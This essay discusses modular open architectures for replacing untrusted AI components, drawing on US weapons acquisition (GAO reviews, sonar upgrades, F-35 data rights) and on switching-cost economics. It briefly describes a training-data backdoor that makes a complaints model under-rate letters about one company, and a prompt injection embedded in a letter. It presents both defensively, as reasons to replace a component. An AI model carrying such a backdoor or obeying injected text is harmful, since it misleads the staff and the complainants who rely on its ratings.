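# Modular Open Architectures as a Way to Replace Untrustworthy AI Components

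## What it takes to replace an AI component

In a modular open architecture, separate parts connect through published interfaces, so the system's owner can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The idea is older than computers. In 1798 the US Army ordered 10,000 muskets from Eli Whitney and asked for interchangeable parts. Until then gunsmiths had made each musket by hand, and a broken one usually went to scrap because repairs were too complicated. Swanson (2024), who was then the Army official in charge of data, engineering and software, tells this story in *Digital Modularity* and adds that the first mass-produced musket with interchangeable parts was the M1842, some four decades after the order.

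Operators of AI systems now hope to do something similar: unplug a model that turns out to be unreliable and plug in another. For example, an office that handles complaints from the public might use software that sends each letter over the internet to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that answers written requests in writing. The software also sends an instruction to summarise the letter in five sentences, list every deadline, and rate the urgency high, medium or low. The instruction and the letter together make up the prompt. The model's answer goes into the case file, and the staff open the urgent cases first. An outside company runs the model and charges for each request.

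### Components, interfaces and standards

A component is a part of this system that does one job and that the office could in principle replace. The language model, the document store and the program that sends the requests are all components. An interface is the agreed form in which two components exchange data and commands. The interface between the office's program and the model specifies what a request must contain (the name of the model, the text, perhaps a limit on the length of the answer) and how the answer comes back.

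An open standard is an interface description that many suppliers support and that anyone can build to. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025), a report from the audit agency of the US Congress, compares it to the wall socket, which lets an American appliance fit any American outlet, whoever made it. Modular design, by contrast, puts each function in its own component, so that changing one component has little effect on the rest of the system. The office's system could be modular and still connect its components through a private interface that only its contractor understands. Not every interface needs an open standard. A large system can have hundreds or thousands of interfaces, and GAO advises programmes to standardise the ones around parts that are likely to change, fail often or have to work with other systems. In the office, the most important of these is the interface between the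 program and the model.

Dividing a system into modules does not by itself make the modules easy to replace. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, showed this with a program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. The program makes an index by producing every rotation of each line (“open the door” also gives “the door open” and “door open the”) and sorting the results alphabetically. Parnas first divided it by the order of the work, with one module to read the lines, one to rotate them, one to sort, one to print, and a fifth to run the other four. Each module is small and has a well-defined interface. But they all depend on how the lines are stored in memory, with four characters packed into each machine word, so a programmer who changes the packing has to change every module.

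In Parnas's other division, a single module handles the storage, and the other modules call it to get what they need. For example, CHAR(r,w,c) returns character number c of word w in line r. The packing can then change without requiring changes to the other modules. Parnas called this principle information hiding. Each module hides a design decision behind an interface that reveals as little as possible of its inner workings.

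Parnas also found a mistake in the better design. The interface of the rotating module specified an order for the rotations that the other modules did not need, which ruled out a good replacement that would have produced them already sorted. A replacement has to supply whatever the rest of the system relies on. The office can make this mistake without writing anything down. If the old model always puts the nearest deadline in the last sentence, and a colleague's script copies that sentence into a calendar, that placement has become part of the interface.

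### The definition in American law

In 2016 Congress turned these engineering ideas into a duty for weapon programmes. Section 4401 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* covers major programmes that enter technology or system development after 1 January 2019, and since 2021 it has covered other defence programmes too, in both cases "to the maximum extent practicable". It defines a modular open system approach (MOSA for short) as "an integrated business and technical strategy" with four elements:

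- The design is modular, with modular interfaces between major systems and their components.
- The programme verifies that the relevant interfaces follow widely supported, consensus-based standards where suitable ones exist. Otherwise it has to obtain a machine-readable description of each interface, its relation to existing standards, and documentation of what the individual fields mean.
- The architecture allows the owner to add, remove or replace major components throughout the system's life.
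- The programme follows the rules on technical data rights, which are the buyer's legal rights to use and share the technical information behind what it bought.

The Department of Defense's *Modular Open Systems Approach* adds in its short definition that the structure should be loosely coupled and highly cohesive. This means each part does one job and depends on the others as little as possible, which is close to what Parnas wanted.

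Much of this is about procurement. The statute lists lower costs, shorter schedules, technical upgrades, interoperability and a catch-all for other benefits while a weapon is in service. Replacing a component because nobody trusts it is not listed, though the wording doesn't exclude it. Openness may also reduce security somewhat. Programme officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces may help adversaries find and exploit weaknesses.

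Congress has since loosened the openness requirement. Sections 4402 and 4403 used to require commercial and consensus-based standards at major interfaces as far as practicable. According to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the defence act of December 2025 replaced that duty with one to define and document the interfaces well enough for a third party's component to fit. The definition in section 4401 still stands; the amendment notes to the U.S. Code's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs* show that the same act changed only a cross-reference there. Losing the standards requirement could matter to someone who needs a replacement quickly. If suppliers already build to a common standard, a substitute may be available, whereas a well-documented private interface only makes it possible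 to build one.

### Three reasons to distrust a component

Suppose the office no longer trusts its model. What it should look for in a substitute depends on why.

The model may do the job badly. For example, its summaries may leave out a deadline whenever the letter gives it in a table. The office then needs a model that summarizes those letters correctly, which could be a newer one from the same supplier. A fresh copy of the old model, or a rival's model with the same weakness, would not fix the problem.

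Or somebody may have tampered with the model. An attacker could have altered the training data so that the model always rates complaints about one particular company as low urgency. This is a backdoor, planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The model may work perfectly on every other letter, so good test results are weak evidence that it is safe. The substitute therefore needs a clean history, documented by records of where it came from and who has handled it since. A copy of the same model from before the tampering would be suitable, but a newer version that the supplier developed from the altered one might still contain the backdoor.

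A harmful change can occur outside the model. *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (Dingler, 2026) recounts how one unreviewed change in May 2025 to the standing instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, pushed politically charged content into thousands of unrelated conversations. Because the fault was in the text of those instructions, replacing the model would not have fixed it. xAI said it would publish its prompts and require review of changes to them.

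A competent, clean model can also be a bad choice to depend on, because its supplier may withdraw it, alter it or restrict its use. Dingler cites an early measurement of alteration, in which the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 on one task fell from 84% in the March 2023 version to 51% in the June version. Formatting changes also broke code output that had run before. A customer who switched versions had, in effect, a new component from the same supplier. In such cases the office wants the old behaviour under different control. It could look to a rival company, or to a model whose files it can keep and run on its own machines. Another model from the same supplier, however good, would leave the office just as dependent on that supplier.

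These wishes can conflict. Keeping a private copy of the old model protects the office from its supplier but also preserves all the model's faults. The office could get the same protection by switching to a rival, but the summaries will change. An office with two complaints may find that no available model resolves both.

### Five conditions of replacement

Whatever the reason for the exchange, five conditions have to hold, and each can fail while the other four are in order.

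1. The office has to know that the model should go. A summary that leaves out a deadline still reads well, and a clerk who sees only the summary has nothing to compare it with. Dingler uses the term silent debt for problems of this sort. Where nobody has specified what a prompt should achieve, failure has no definition, and where nobody tests, a decline gives no signal. Money makes it worse, because a team can rerun ordinary software tests for next to nothing, while every test of a language model costs a fee per request.

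2. It needs a sound substitute. The only other model to which the office may lawfully send confidential letters could miss the same deadlines. Or the second supplier turns out to be reselling the first supplier's model under another name.

3. It has to be able to connect the substitute. The new supplier may expect requests in a different layout or accept only shorter letters, and the office's program stops with an error. If a contractor wrote that program and kept the rights to it, the office may not even be free to repair it.

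4. It has to requalify the system, which means repeating the testing and official approval that a changed component calls for. An office that skips this step learns from an angry complainant that the new model rates eviction notices as low urgency. An office that does everything properly may find that its data-protection approval names the old model and takes five months to renew, and for those five months the distrusted model stays at work.

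5. It has to clear up what the old model left. Thousands of faulty summaries sit in the case files, and if the software sends earlier summaries along with each follow-up letter, the new model may repeat their omissions. The old supplier may still hold copies of the letters. Some of the remains are legal obligations. Among the failures that Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024), in *Specifications*, collected is that of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a refund. The airline eventually had to honour it, and a better chatbot would not have cancelled the promise.

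An interface standard mainly helps with connecting the new component. If both suppliers accept requests in the same layout, the office changes an address and a model name, and the program runs. A standard also tends to attract more suppliers, which widens the choice of substitutes and weakens lock-in (a buyer's dependence on a supplier because leaving costs more than it gains). A clean boundary lets testers see which parts of the system have stayed the same. The standard does not help the office notice that deadlines are missing or correct the case files.

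Swanson distinguishes interoperability, the ability of two systems to exchange and use information, from interchangeability, the ability to replace one component with another. She writes that many products have open programming interfaces but are still tightly bound to their makers' own technology underneath, so a buyer cannot really replace them. She proposes a reference architecture, a set of templates for building the parts as well as joining them. US weapon programmes have been trying to apply such ideas for decades, with mixed results.

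### Why a language model is an unusual module

Parnas's CHAR function has exactly one correct answer for every valid request. If a new storage module always returns that answer, the replacement makes no difference to the other modules. The interface description specifies both how the modules exchange data and what the storage module must return.

A language model takes in one string of text and returns another, an interface that *LLMON* (Hind, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares unfavourably with ordinary programming. The instruction and the letter arrive in the same string, and nothing reliably keeps them apart, so a complainant who writes "rate this letter as high urgency" may get a high rating. This is called prompt injection. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt, and a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. The office's instruction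 is in plain English, but in practice it is partly tailored to one model. An organisation that has spent months refining its prompts therefore has a reason not to switch models.

Hind and colleagues at IBM propose a markup language that labels each stretch of text as an instruction, data or something else, and report large gains in accuracy in preliminary tests. Developers can use the labels in training and in the software that runs the model. The labels would make the interface richer, but a replacement model would also have to support them.

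A language model's inner workings are also more thoroughly hidden than Parnas had in mind. The programmer of his storage module knows the hidden decision and can write down what other programmers may rely on, but nobody has such a list for a language model. Stoica and colleagues note that finding the source of an error is far from trivial even with access to all of a model's parameters. Dingler cites a study of twenty professional developers by Liang and colleagues, in which even people who had written dozens of prompts failed to form a reliable picture of how the model would behave. The office therefore has to run tests to find out what it has been relying on.

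Engineers can tighten the form of the answer by using structured output, which makes the reply fit a fixed layout: a summary, a list of dates, and an urgency field that accepts only three values. The software can restrict the model while it writes, or let it write freely and repair the result afterwards. According to Dingler, restriction guarantees the layout but can make the model's reasoning worse, while repair needs no special support from the supplier, which makes it easier to switch suppliers. Either way, as Stoica and colleagues point out, such formats typically specify the syntax of an answer but not its meaning. For example, a model could rate every letter "medium" and still satisfy the format.

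The missing piece is a specification, which Stoica and colleagues divide into a statement of what the task should accomplish and a way of checking the result. For the task "solve x³ − x = 0", the equation provides both, since anyone can substitute 0, 1 or −1 and see that it holds. "Summarise this letter and rate its urgency" provides neither. It leaves open whether to include a deadline that passed last year, and whether a letter is urgent because the writer is furious or because a legal time limit is near. The old model handled these cases one letter at a time, without a stated rule, and a new model will handle some of them differently even when it uses the interface correctly.

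The office can still write a contract for the component, but Dingler argues that it will be partial and statistical. It might require that at least 95% of answers fit the layout, and that the model reach a set accuracy on a reference collection of letters with known good answers. Tools such as DSPy build on such contracts. The developer states what a step must do, and the software searches for wording that gets the current model to do it. The prompt thus becomes a hidden and replaceable decision in something like Parnas's sense. The search needs a specification and test cases before it can start.

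Two models can also have the same average score but fail on different cases. Suppose the old model and the new one each handle 950 of 1,000 reference letters correctly. If they fail on entirely different letters, replacing the old model fixes 50 cases and creates 50 regressions, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, while the score stays the same. Researchers have measured how often models differ in this way. It matters to the office which 50 letters the new model gets wrong, because its staff have learned where the old model fails and don't know where the new one does.

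## What US weapon programmes got from modular open systems

The US Department of Defense has been trying for about thirty years to build weapons whose parts it can replace. Most of those parts are radars, engines and missile electronics, not AI models. But the department's experience shows how often parts of a modular design actually get replaced, and what can go wrong when they do.

### From encouragement to law

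In the mid-1990s the Department of Defense began encouraging programmes to use open specifications for weapons electronics. In 2016 Congress required major programmes to use modular open systems, starting in January 2019. That month, the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force called the approach a "warfighting imperative" in a joint memorandum. GAO later found that three decades of efforts in policy and law had not led to consistent use.

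Much of the duty is planning. A major programme must explain in its acquisition strategy (the plan for developing and buying the weapon) which parts belong to the basic platform, which are separate components, and how those components might change. Its invitation to bidders must list the minimum set of major components. Before full development begins, a senior official must confirm in writing that the programme has clearly defined its main interfaces and arranged to get the intellectual property rights it needs. The official can also excuse the programme by stating in writing that a modular open system is not practicable.

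These steps come early because every replaceable component needs a boundary, and adding one to a finished design is expensive. But the supporting regulations came late. The department started revising its contract rules on data rights for interfaces in 2012 and was still drafting the changes in late 2024.

### What 20 programmes reported

For its January 2025 review, GAO chose 20 programmes that started after the 2016 act. Nine were major programmes, a category with a threshold of $525 million for research and development or $3.065 billion for procurement, in 2020 dollars. The other 11 used the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and weapons that should be ready within five years. GAO took up to three of the newest middle-tier programmes from each service and excluded major programmes that were highly classified or in litigation.

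Fourteen of the 20 programmes reported using a modular open system. These were five of the nine major programmes and nine of the 11 middle-tier ones, and they included all six Army programmes. GAO read their documents and interviewed officials but did not check whether the designs matched the descriptions.

The 14 programmes used the approach for different purposes. The Army's programme for the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a tilt-rotor, studied what drives the maintenance costs of existing aircraft and designed its architecture to lower them. It also scored competing bids partly on the quality of their modular design. An Army engine programme concentrated on the interface between engine and aircraft, so that the engine would fit aircraft from different builders. The Space Force wanted common communication interfaces for satellites that it replaces in batches, to let new companies compete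 for each batch.

The Navy's Constellation class frigate is also one of the 14. Its acquisition strategy discussed modularity in general terms, but none of its planning documents identified the ship's major components, although this was required. Navy officials explained that other offices develop many of the ship's systems. Only four programmes listed the minimum set of components in their invitations to bidders. The officials who were supposed to catch such gaps told GAO that they had little capacity to review these details and relied on their subordinates.

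Six programmes had decided against a modular open system, and some had good reasons. The Space Force's weather programme planned just two satellites, and officials saw little point in paying for upgrades that would be too expensive to install after launch. Pentagon engineering officials replied that other satellites could have reused the components. The Navy's Conventional Prompt Strike, a hypersonic missile, had an urgent deadline, and its flight vehicle came from an earlier project that had not used a modular design.

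The choice to use a modular open system depended heavily on a programme's leaders, as two closely related missiles show. The Navy's AARGM-ER and the Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon both adapt an older Navy missile. The Navy programme decided that it could not afford a modular open system, and its officials could not recall whether anyone had made a business case for one. The Air Force programme at first proposed only to repackage the existing electronics in a body that fits inside an F-35A. Its leaders rejected this plan because every later upgrade would have required adapting new parts to a proprietary design. The programme instead got funding to use an Air Force standard for air-launched weapons. Officials expect this to make development slower and more expensive, but later changes much cheaper.

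The clearest disappointment was the B-52 bomber's new radar. The programme planned a modular radar that would accept new technology through 2050 and beyond, and it expected to save development time by using more existing components. It was then ordered to use an existing radar to reduce costs. Making that radar modular would have cost an estimated $40 million to $60 million and required more testing, so the programme dropped the idea, partly to protect its schedule. Test failures and other problems still delayed the programme by 10 months. Buyers of AI software may face the same choice, since the cheapest product is often a finished one whose parts they cannot separate.

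### Coordination, security and the follow-up

A substitute developed for one aircraft helps another only if both use compatible interfaces. GAO therefore asked nine offices, each responsible for a group of programmes, how they coordinated modular designs. Two had a formal process, four relied on their ordinary programme reviews, one coordinated only purchases of commercial parts, and two had no formal process. The Army's aviation office set up a board in 2022 that meets monthly to look for components that several aircraft could share. Programmes elsewhere often had to buy their own licences for standards, and the Air Force's materiel command asked for money to hire specialists but did not get it.

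Open interfaces also require security planning, and there is little sign that testing has kept up. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that only four of 19 middle-tier programmes had completed or planned the recommended cybersecurity assessments before moving to their next stage. That count includes both modular and other designs, so it does not show that openness made systems less secure.

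GAO made 14 recommendations in the January 2025 review. It asked for a method of comparing costs and benefits, better checks on planning documents, coordination within each service, an estimate of the staff and money needed, and clearer policy. The department agreed with all 14 and, according to GAO, had carried out three by August 2026, all by issuing or updating guidebooks. The Air Force and Army expected to finish most of their remaining work by March 2027. In June 2026, a department representative told GAO that the department planned to stop setting requirements for modular systems in policy. Acquisition leaders would instead expect every programme to use one, and specialists would work out the details.

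Reported adoption has stayed high. Most programmes in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) expected to use a modular open system, though few planned to combine it with the practices that GAO thinks make it worthwhile, such as testing parts together in a virtual copy of the weapon or fielding a basic version first and improving it in stages. A year later the count was 13 of 19 major programmes and 16 of 23 middle-tier ones. Conventional Prompt Strike, which had become an adopter by then, reported that contractors hesitated to accept new standards. Two other programmes said their greatest difficulty was that policies and standards changed after they had begun verifying their designs.

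These counts cover designs and intentions, so they can include a programme that has never replaced a part. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability, so many of the modular designs are not yet in service, and it will be years before anyone knows how easily their components can be replaced.

### A sonar that changed every two years

The best-documented exchange of parts began long before the law. In the mid-1990s foreign submarines were becoming much quieter, and the US Navy was about to lose its advantage in detecting them. It also had little money for a new sonar. Acquisition Talk's *Podcast risk taking commercial tech and the ARCI program with Bill Johnson* (2022), an interview with the programme's former deputy manager, reports that the research and development budget for undersea sonar fell by 70% after the Cold War.

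The Navy's response was Acoustic Rapid COTS (commercial off-the-shelf) Insertion, or A-RCI. *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion* (Boudreau, 2006) describes how the Navy divided a tightly integrated sonar into hardware and software that could change on separate schedules, while strictly controlling the key interfaces. The Navy also stopped letting the prime contractor choose the parts. Instead, small companies, universities and government laboratories competed to supply the algorithms, and the contractor integrated the winning entries and installed them on submarines.

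A group of developers, evaluators and Navy users judged the algorithms in four steps:

1. They surveyed algorithms that other research programmes had already paid for, and picked out promising ones.
2. They tested the more mature algorithms on recordings of real submarines and real ocean noise, using the same data and measures for every competitor. Artificial data had done little to reveal problems.
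3. An integrator combined the successful algorithms into a complete processing chain, which an independent group tested with people from the fleet.
4. The same group tested the chain at sea. Formal certification came later, after the new software had become part of the full sonar system.

The second step is what the complaints office would do with its reference letters, and it dealt with a similar problem. Nobody can specify in advance exactly what a good sonar algorithm should report for every noise in the sea, so the Navy could compare competitors only because it had kept recordings of what its submarines had heard.

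By Boudreau's account, the programme worked very well. Each submarine was scheduled to get new software every two years and new processors every four, and the sonar's lifetime cost improved by nearly five to one compared with the old system. Acquisition Talk reports a 60-fold fall in the real cost of processing, a seven-fold gain in sensor performance and 40% fewer false alarms. Those figures accompany an interview with a man who helped run the programme, and they measure the whole change from the old sonar, not whether each later replacement was an improvement.

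The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) was less impressed. In *Acoustic Rapid Commercial Off-the-Shelf (COTS) Insertion for Sonar*, which covers tests in 2008, DOT&E accepted that the sonar was better than its predecessors but had too little data to conclude that the annual upgrades improved it further. The Navy had deployed the first submarine with the 2006 software in June 2008, during a test period that ran from March to December.

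The Navy had completed its evaluation of the 2000 version in 2003 but had not completed evaluations of the next three, which DOT&E blamed on the speed of the upgrades. When the testers reported on the 2009 version in November 2012, DOT&E found performance in the missions tested unchanged from earlier versions.

In preliminary results, DOT&E found that operators detected and classified submarines faster with the 2013 version than with the 2011 version. In its final report, in June 2018, DOT&E judged the 2013 version effective against moderately quiet submarines. By then the Navy was about to start testing the 2015 version. The delays continued into the next decade. DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* records that by the end of 2022 the 2017 and 2019 versions had been partly tested in a laboratory but had not been tested at sea or evaluated for cybersecurity.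 The Navy had not made ships and submarines available in time.

So the sonar met two of the five conditions of replacement unusually well, since the Navy had a choice of substitutes and could connect them. But the Navy repeatedly fell behind on requalification, and Boudreau calls traditional operational testing a major burden that obstructed the pace of development. The tests seem to have been too slow for a modular system, and the Navy also seems to have been changing software faster than it could find out whether the changes helped. An upgrade that adds nothing wastes some money, but an operator who removes a part out of distrust needs evidence that the new one is better before relying on it.

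### Whether it saves money

The five-to-one figure is the strongest number in favour of modularity, but it is hard to interpret because Boudreau attributes the lower cost to several changes at once, including commercial processors, reused software, fewer spare parts and less maintenance training. Commercial computing was also getting cheaper for everybody, so a closed sonar with commercial processors might have achieved part of the saving, but there was none to compare.

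The newer programmes provide even less evidence. None of the 20 in GAO's review could produce a formal cost-benefit analysis for its decision to adopt or reject the approach. The department did supply two outside studies, one from a graduate programme and one by a consultant for Army aviation. The consultant's study generally supported savings from sharing parts, but nobody had validated it. Pentagon cost officials also mentioned savings from open systems in submarine combat systems and the P-8A patrol aircraft, though nobody had instructed them to study the effect on maintenance costs generally.

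Programmes that refused to use modular open systems objected that the extra cost and delay come now, while they have a budget and a deadline to meet. In a 2023 survey by the department, programmes said that opening up an existing system was costly because they had to pay for redesign and for rights to the interfaces. GAO answers that buying a weapon may account for only 30% of its lifetime cost, while operating and maintaining it takes about 70%. This is a good reason to look beyond the purchase price, but it doesn't show how much of the 70% a modular design would save.

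As a rough calculation, if modularity costs an extra amount C at the start and saves an amount s each time a component is replaced, it pays for itself after n replacements when n × s is greater than C. For the B-52 radar, C was about $50 million. With five upgrades by 2050, each would have to save more than $10 million, ignoring interest. That may well be realistic, but the programme made only an informal analysis before it gave up. For two satellites that nobody will upgrade in orbit, n is zero unless other satellites reuse the parts. For the sonar, which gets new software every two years, n is high, and it would be higher still for AI models that suppliers replace every few months. The cost of testing to requalify the system after each replacement reduces s.

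GAO's first recommendation was that the department develop a proper method for such comparisons. In its February 2025 guidebook, the department tells programmes to analyse costs and benefits but gives no specific way to do so. In June 2026 it told GAO that it was not pursuing a method and would instead focus on making modular design a core element of its contract solicitations. As a result, more programmes will probably adopt the approach without a way to tell whether they should.

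### From sonar to AI models

The Army has applied the approach to AI models in Project Linchpin, which lists replaceability among its principles. Linchpin was not one of the 20 programmes GAO reviewed, so the adoption figures are not evidence of how well it works.

The Navy had recordings for testing every new sonar algorithm. A buyer that wants to be able to replace its AI models likewise needs its own collection of realistic test cases, which suppliers cannot tune their models to in advance. The Navy also expected competitors to share code and design information, and people who worked on the sonar warned Boudreau that a company with rights to one part of a system can use them as leverage over the rest. A commercial AI company may refuse to share that much about its model. The Army could still replace the model through a common interface, but it would have to rely more heavily on testing,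 where the Navy fell years behind.

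## The cost of changing supplier

A standard interface helps a buyer connect a new component, but it helps much less if the buyer can't afford to leave the old supplier, or if only that supplier has the manuals and source code that anyone else would need. The switching cost is everything a buyer must spend or lose to change supplier, including retraining, retesting and lost output. A high switching cost locks the buyer in, as has happened to the US government with the F-35 fighter.

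### The F-35's missing data

When the F-35 programme began, the Pentagon thought it would be cheaper to have contractors do most of the maintenance, so it did not require Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, to hand over the technical data military mechanics would need to do the work themselves. According to Air Force Times' *GAO blasts contractor-led F-35 maintenance as costly, slow* (2023), Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said this approach created "a perpetual monopoly" and called it "acquisition malpractice".

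American law ties the government's data rights mainly to who paid for the development. According to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), the government gets unlimited rights to information from work it paid for in full, and narrower rights where a company used its own money. The government also gets unlimited rights to two kinds of data regardless of who paid. The first, form, fit and function data, describes a part from the outside in enough detail to tell whether another part could replace it. The second covers operation, maintenance, installation and training, but excludes detailed manufacturing or process data, which describe how the maker produces the part. Mechanics sometimes need those details for a repair, and officials and contractors disagree about how much the government may ask for.

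The government can get a description of a part's interface but not always of its inner workings, which resembles Parnas's information hiding. A rival company could use the interface description to design a new part, but a mechanic repairing the old one needs to know what is inside it.

Legal rights are also of little use without the documents. A programme has to order them in its contracts and then check thousands of deliveries. Lockheed Martin told reporters that it delivers all the data its contracts require, and that the government has unlimited rights to the maintenance data it has received. Even if both statements are true, the mechanics can still lack what they need. In March 2025 the programme was still buying an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts. The data it reviewed were often out of date because the contractor delivered fixed copies, so the programme paid to see the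 current version in the contractor's own systems.

The gaps slow down even simple jobs. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft* (2023) surveyed all 15 F-35 installations. Of the 14 that answered a question about part numbers, seven had to ask a contractor for them about half the time or more, and three always had to. Lockheed Martin owned the database that held the numbers. Mechanics at one installation told GAO that if they had the part numbers, they would not need contractors on the flight line. During one deployment, a unit had to bring a manufacturer's representative to its ship by helicopter to repair an ejection seat.

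For more difficult repairs, the services sent 73% of components back to the original manufacturers in March 2023. Military depots took 72 days on average to repair a component, while Air Force Times reports an average of 141 days for repairs overall. The depots may have had easier jobs, but their staff also complained that the manuals were too vague for them to repair some parts or even learn how. Corrosion is a continuing problem. Mechanics told GAO they could not repair significant corrosion without contractors, and that there were too few of them to do it quickly.

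Missing data also restrict competition. A rival company that wants to bid for repair work needs the same documents as the military depots. The services already maintain the software of other aircraft and wanted to do the same for the F-35, but by 2023 the programme had not acquired the source code, so only the companies that had written its eight million lines could repair it. One subcontractor hesitated to share its designs with the government because Lockheed Martin might obtain them, and disputes of this kind delayed some depot work until about 2028.

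It is hard to tell how much of the F-35's poor record comes from missing data. GAO also blames slow funding and heavy reliance on contractors, and programme officials considered funding the main historical reason for depot delays. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the aircraft could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time in 2021, but only 44% in 2025. Shortages of spare parts, corrosion and late software contributed to the decline.

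Buying the data later is possible but expensive, because the supplier knows the government cannot buy it elsewhere. In a Pentagon survey of more than 200 programmes, nearly half considered the price they were offered for data or rights unfair or unreasonable. GAO recommended a long-term plan for the F-35's intellectual property in 2014. The programme released one in July 2025, but in June 2026 GAO still considered the recommendation not fully carried out. The programme's recovery plan needs $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. It includes some money for technical data, but GAO found that it does not address the long-standing problem of access to that data.

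The Army's Stryker armoured vehicle shows that a buyer can get more data rights by asking for them while companies are bidding. The Army never obtained unlimited rights to the data for the basic vehicle, and in 2024 it gave the maker a support contract without competition, worth about $534 million over five years. For a newer version with a 30-millimetre gun, the Army gave bidders a better score if they offered more data rights, and it got a complete technical package for the weapon and for its integration with the vehicle. But officials told GAO that excessive demands for data rights raise the price or discourage companies from bidding.

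The complaints office should ask similar questions about its language model before it signs a contract. It will want to own its prompts, the program that sends the requests, its reference letters and the record of answers that staff had to correct. If a contractor keeps all of these, the standard interface will not help the office much, because it will have very little of its own to connect to a new model.

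### When it is worth leaving

*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) traces switching costs to investments that a buyer has made in one seller and would have to repeat for another. The prompts that the office wrote for a particular model are one example.

In the simplest case, buyers don't lose from the cost of changing supplier. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) describes a model with one buyer, two identical sellers and two periods. Suppose it costs either seller $5 million to serve the buyer in each period, and it costs the buyer $3 million to change seller. In the second period, the rival can offer a price of $5 million at best, so switching would cost the buyer $8 million in total. The current seller can therefore keep the buyer while charging just under $8 million. But both sellers foresee this extra $3 million and compete for it at the start,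 which pushes the first price down to $2 million. The buyer pays $10 million over the two periods, which is what the service cost to provide. In general, the prices are c₁ − s in the first period and c₂ + s in the second, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of providing the service in each period and s is the switching cost, so s cancels out of the total.

Farrell and Klemperer think real markets usually work less well than this. Sellers may waste the expected profit on marketing, and buyers who can vary the quantity will buy too much when the price is low and too little when it is high. On balance, Farrell and Klemperer expect switching costs to raise prices, though Klemperer admits there is little convincing evidence from actual markets. The model is also limited to two equally good sellers and a buyer who never leaves. An early discount may compensate a buyer for high prices later, but it does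 not remove a component that has become unsafe.

A rule for deciding when to leave follows from the same reasoning. Let a be the yearly advantage of the new supplier, h the yearly harm that the change avoids, T the number of years for which the buyer will benefit, and S the switching cost. Ignoring interest, the buyer should change supplier when

T × (a + h) > S.

If changing supplier brings $2 million a year for four years, the total gain is $8 million. That covers a switching cost of $3 million but not one of $9 million. Money the buyer has already spent on the old supplier does not count, unless switching means spending it again.

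For an operator who distrusts a component, h is the hard number to estimate. Suppose the $2 million covers only the saving in price and running costs, and the old model also has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. The expected harm is $0.5 million a year, which raises the total gain to $10 million and justifies the $9 million cost of changing. But the operator won't know whether the chance is 1% or 0.1%, and at 0.1% it should keep the old model.

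T matters too, and for AI models it can be short. If something better will replace the new model after a year, the gain is only $2 million, which does not cover the $3 million cost. But some of that cost may not recur. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a buyer pays once for each product, from transaction costs, which it pays at every change. The office can reuse its collection of reference letters to test every later model, so its second change of supplier should be cheaper than its first.

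A buyer can use the same numbers to decide whether to pay for a modular design. Suppose the design costs $2 million and reduces the cost of changing supplier from $9 million to $3 million. If p is the chance that the buyer will need to change supplier, the design saves 6p million dollars on average, so it is worth its cost when p is greater than one third.

That threshold applies to a buyer that has to change supplier whatever it costs, for example because the current one has gone out of business. If the change is optional and worth $8 million, a buyer without the modular design would keep its supplier. The design then gives the buyer a net gain of $5 million ($8 million minus $3 million) instead of a saving of $6 million, so p has to exceed 40%.

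A modular design can also save a buyer money without a change of supplier. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, the current seller can charge its own cost plus the buyer's switching cost, so reducing the switching cost by $6 million reduces the seller's later price by the same amount. But a seller that expects this will offer a smaller initial discount, so buyers benefit most if they are already locked in or received no initial discount.

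### The value of choosing part by part

A modular design also lets the buyer combine the best parts from several suppliers. Clark and Baldwin (2002), in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*, treat this freedom as an option, a right its owner doesn't have to use. The buyer can adopt a better version of a module if one appears and otherwise keep the old one. They estimate the value of the whole system by adding up the net option values of the modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular architecture. A module's option value depends on how widely the possible designs differ in quality, what it costs to try them out, and how visible the module is to the rest of the system, since a module that many others depend on is expensive to replace.

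Suppose three suppliers each offer a complete system of four modules. A buyer who has to choose a whole system also gets the winner's weaker modules. A buyer who can mix them picks the best of three versions for each module. If the modules are equally important and independent, mixing is worth √4, or twice, as much as picking the best whole system. For n modules the ratio is √n, which takes four steps to derive:

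1. Let the value of a whole system, compared with an average one, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The system's value is the sum of the values of n equal, independent modules. Variances of independent quantities add up, so each module has a variance of σ²/n and a standard deviation of σ/√n.

2. Let Q(k) be the expected value of the best of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics* uses Q(k) in this way for the expected best of k designs made in parallel. Q(1) is 0, because a single draw offers no choice, and Q(3) is about 0.85.

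3. The best of k whole systems is then worth σ × Q(k) more than an average system.

4. The best of k versions of one module is worth (σ/√n) × Q(k). With n modules the total is n × (σ/√n) × Q(k), which equals √n × σ × Q(k).

If the value of a whole system has a standard deviation of $4 million, the best of three systems is worth about $3.4 million more than an average one. The best mixture of four modules, chosen from the 12 that make up those three systems, is worth about $6.8 million more than an average system.

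The advantage shrinks if a supplier that is good at one module tends to be good at the others as well. Let ρ be the correlation between the values of any two modules from the same supplier. The best version of each module is worth as much as before, but whole systems now vary more, because a supplier's strengths come together. The variance of a whole system is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent modules, so the ratio becomes

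√(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

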